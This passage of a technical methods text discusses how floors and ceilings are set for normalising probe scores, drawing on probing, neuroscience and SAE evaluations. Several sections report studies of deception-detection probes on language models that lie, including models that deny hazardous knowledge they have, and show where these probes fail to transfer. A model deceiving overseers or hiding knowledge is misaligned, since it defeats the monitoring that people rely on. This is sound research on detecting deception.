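If the floor and ceiling are close together, small errors in either of them, or in the probe's raw score, greatly change the normalised score. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested whether the probes still tracked the truth on Bob's hard questions. The floor was the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling was the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts.

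On average, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best method scored 0.79, which gave it a normalised score of 0.75. On questions about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling was 0.93, so a probe with an AUROC of about 0.85 had a normalised score of −0.93. On questions about authors, the floor and ceiling both rounded to 0.64, and the normalised scores ranged from −23.80 to 5.38.

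Mallen and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the AUROCs over datasets before computing one ratio. Averaging the best method's 11 separate ratios would have given 0.27 instead of 0.75.

An error in the ceiling matters even when the range between floor and ceiling is wide. If a probe scores 0.70 and the floor is 0.50, its normalised score is 0.50 with the true ceiling of 0.90, but 0.67 with an estimated ceiling of 0.80. Setting an unknown ceiling to 1 is safer because it can only lower the normalised score. Garg did this when re-examining published probes of language models.

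One of those probes decodes the board from a transformer trained on Othello moves. The ceiling here is 1, because the moves determine the board. A linear probe that labels each square as black, white or empty reached an accuracy of 0.74. The floor was 0.80, set by a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores all later flips, so the probe's normalised score is −0.30. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, the floor was 0.81 and a linear probe reached 0.99, about 92% of the headroom.

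### Skyline models

Belinkov asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8% is high or low, and calls the upper point of comparison a skyline. As skylines, researchers have used human performance, the best published result on the task, or a dedicated model trained to predict the property without being restricted to the frozen activations.

These skylines describe the task rather than the representation. If a dedicated model beats the probe, then by Pimentel and colleagues' argument the activations probably still contain the information, but in a form the probe can't extract. Human performance is not a strict limit, since a probe can learn quirks of the labels that people would not guess.

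### The noise ceiling in neuroscience

Neuroscientists often need a ceiling on model scores because their measurements are noisy. In representational similarity analysis, they record each participant's brain activity for a set of stimuli and compute a matrix of how different the activity patterns are for each pair of stimuli. A computational model of the brain area predicts such a matrix, and its score is the average correlation between its prediction and each participant's matrix. Even the true model would score below 1, because participants differ and the recordings contain noise.

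Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, estimate the true model's score from both sides:

1. *Upper bound*: average all participants' matrices, correlate this average with each participant's matrix, and take the mean. The result is too high because each participant's own noise is part of the average.
2. *Lower bound*: correlate each participant's matrix with the average of the others, and take the mean. The result is too low because the average of a limited number of people is itself noisy.

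For ordinary correlation, they first put each matrix on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A simple case shows how far apart the bounds can be. Suppose each matrix is the true one plus independent noise, the noise has s times the variance of the true values, and there are n participants. With many stimuli, the expected correlations are

true model = 1/√(1 + s)

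upper bound = √(1 + s/n) / √(1 + s)

lower bound = 1/√((1 + s)(1 + s/(n − 1)))

For s = 3 this gives:

| Participants | Lower bound | True model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With four participants, dividing the true model's score by the lower bound would give 1.41, and dividing it by the upper bound would give 0.76. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* avoids the problem by plotting the lower bound beside the scores without dividing by it.

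Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and getting better measurements if it reaches a ceiling far below 1. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that researchers cannot statistically reject a model at the ceiling, and would need more data to find its remaining faults.

A neural network's activations can be recorded almost without noise, so most of the noise in probing comes from the labels. If several people label each example, the same leave-one-out calculation shows how well a perfect probe could agree with one person's labels.

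### A probe trained on the test dataset

Researchers can get an upper bound on a probe's score on a new dataset by refitting the probe on that dataset, as Jayabahu did. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) call the refitted probe the Upper-Bound Probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They split each test dataset in half, train a logistic regression on one half and test it on the other.

They compared it with probes trained on a separate collection of lies. The table gives AUROCs at a layer about two thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

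| What the model lies about | Response probe | Follow-up probe | Upper-Bound Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own properties, in a persuasion game | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Having hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

In the last row, a linear probe can separate the lies from the honest answers, so the low scores come from a failure to transfer. For Gemma-2-27B on the multiple-choice questions, however, the response probe scored 0.48 and the Upper-Bound Probe only 0.61, so even perfect transfer would have gained little.

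The ceiling set by the Upper-Bound Probe is more comparable with the follow-up probe than with the response probe. The Upper-Bound Probe and the follow-up probe both use the activation after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in, whereas the response probe uses the average activation over the response itself.

A random split also lets the ceiling probe use every shortcut in the dataset. In the last row, a response counts as a lie if the model denies knowledge that it has, so a probe that only recognised denials could score very well. The 0.95 may therefore be a bound on recognising denials rather than on detecting lies. The format shortcut in evaluation-awareness data would raise a ceiling in the same way.

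Training a text-only classifier on the same split can reveal whether wording alone predicts the labels. When Garg did this for two published datasets of statements comparing numbers, counts of short character and word sequences predicted truth with 97–99% accuracy. A probe can barely beat that score, so its accuracy on those datasets shows almost nothing about the model. On translated statements, a text classifier trained on the number comparisons was at chance (49%), while the published probes reached 97%. This transfer test can therefore show more about the model, because a probe can score far above the text classifier.

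### Supervised feature dictionaries

An SAE needs a different ceiling because its output is a whole dictionary. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one from labelled examples of the Mary-and-John task, known as indirect object identification. Each sentence has three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name and the order in which the two first appear. The feature for a value of an attribute is a difference between means,

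u(Mary) = mean activation when the correct name is Mary − mean activation overall

and the dictionary reconstructs an activation as the overall mean plus one feature for each attribute. To change the correct name from Mary to Alex, one subtracts u(Mary) and adds u(Alex).

They computed these features from 20,000 sentences for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses in the task, then applied three tests to both the supervised dictionary and SAEs.

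The *sufficiency* test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's preference for the correct name remains. This preference is a difference in logits, which is about 3.3 when the activations are unchanged.

*Necessity* keeps only what the dictionary failed to reconstruct, added to the mean activation. If the dictionary captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as using the mean alone. With D for the preference,

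necessity = 1 − |D(remainder) − D(mean)| / |D(original) − D(mean)|

The *control* test edits one attribute and checks whether the model makes the same prediction as it does with the activation from a real sentence that has the new value. The supervised edit exchanges one feature for another, so the SAE was allowed to change two latents in total. The researchers also recorded how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of attributes could pass by overwriting the whole activation.

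Standard SAEs trained on sentences from the task scored well on sufficiency and necessity but much worse than the supervised dictionary on control. Allowing edits to more latents helped only slightly. Two newer types, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary on control. Standard SAEs trained on general web text scored poorly on all three tests. An SAE with its directions frozen at random scored much worse on control than a trained one, and its score provides a floor for comparison.

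The good result for the TopK SAEs comes from favourable conditions. They were trained only on sentences from the task and used exactly three latents per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary. In their best-scoring setting, the search also chose the latents separately for each edit, with access to the target activation.

A smaller test used a small model that writes children's stories, with TopK SAEs trained on the same general data as the model. The model had to recall an animal and a sport from earlier in the text. Replacing the activation with one from a story with a different animal made the model favour the new animal 77.1% of the time. The supervised edit did so 73% of the time, and changing up to eight SAE latents did not match the supervised edit.

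The 73% also shows that a supervised dictionary gives an estimate of what is possible, not a strict limit. The dictionary depends on the attributes the researchers chose. When Makelov and colleagues instead described the sentences by their first, second and third names, the dictionary approximated the model badly. An SAE that divided the information differently could in principle beat such a dictionary.

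### Choosing the best probe afterwards

Researchers can also take the best of many candidates as the ceiling. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes for Gemma 2 9B on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Sixteen of the pairs targeted a particular type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or forgery. Across ten test datasets, the mean AUCs (the same measure as AUROC) were:

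| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with generic instructions | 0.689 | – |
| One universal probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The universal probe's normalised score is 0.032/0.108, or about 30%, with the baseline as the floor and the last row as the ceiling. Achieving most of the apparent improvement over the baseline therefore requires a different probe for each dataset.

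However, the researchers chose the best probes after seeing their scores on the test data, so the ceiling is partly due to luck. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, so an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors, the highest score would on average be 1.77 standard errors too high, or about 0.13. The real inflation is smaller because all probes are tested on the same responses and many behave alike. If their errors had a correlation of 0.85, the inflation would be about 0.05. Most of the other datasets are larger, which reduces it further.

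Natarajan and colleagues tested how stable the choice was by picking the best probe on half of each dataset and ranking all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. The chosen probes' mean AUC on the halves not used to choose them would be a fairer ceiling than 0.797.

They also generated a synthetic dataset for each type of deception. The type determines the probe in advance, so a lucky choice of probe cannot raise the score. The matching probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight, compared with about three expected from random matching among the 16 probes. This is good evidence that knowing the type helps, but it does not confirm the figure of 0.797, which comes from different data. Several of the synthetic datasets were also easy for many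 probes, matching or not.

One dataset, lies about known facts under pressure, has a large influence on the ceiling. The baseline scored 0.374 on it and the best type-specific probe scored 0.697, which contributes 0.032 to the average gain of 0.108. But 0.374 is below chance, and reversing the baseline probe would give 0.626. Garg advises against normalising when the floor is well below chance.

The choice of ceiling matters even more. Probes trained on 80% of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on the remaining 20% in nine of the ten datasets. If 0.99 is the ceiling, the universal probe covers about 11% of the range and the best type-specific probes about 36%. These percentages may be too low, because the ceiling probes could use shortcuts specific to each dataset.

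### Comparable conditions and saturated scores

A ceiling should use the same activations, amount of training data and type of probe as the score it bounds, unless the comparison is meant to measure the effect of one of these. In Garg's simulation, the exact headroom before the shift was 0.81, and the probe recovered 78% of it. With linear models for both the floor and the ceiling, the headroom was 0.62, and a linear probe that also received the simple inputs recovered 95% of it. The 78% is a share of all the available information, while the 95% is a share of only the linearly readable information.

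Scores at the maximum cannot be used to rank layers or methods. Moustafa and colleagues tested the Upper-Bound Probe at two depths in Mistral, and it scored 1.00 on the first two datasets at both, so these scores don't show which layer separates the lies better. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports a similar problem in measuring how the gap between training and test scores shrinks with more data. In one setting, both scores were saturated and the gap was about zero throughout, so the trend could only be measured in another setting, where scores were below the maximum.

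Harder examples or fewer training examples can bring the scores back into a useful range. Another option is a measure that does not saturate, such as the t value used by Nili and colleagues. They fit a linear discriminant to half of the data, project the other half onto it, and divide the difference between the two class means by its standard error. If the classes are 6 standard deviations apart at one layer and 12 at another, accuracy is close to 100% at both, but the t value is twice as large at the second.
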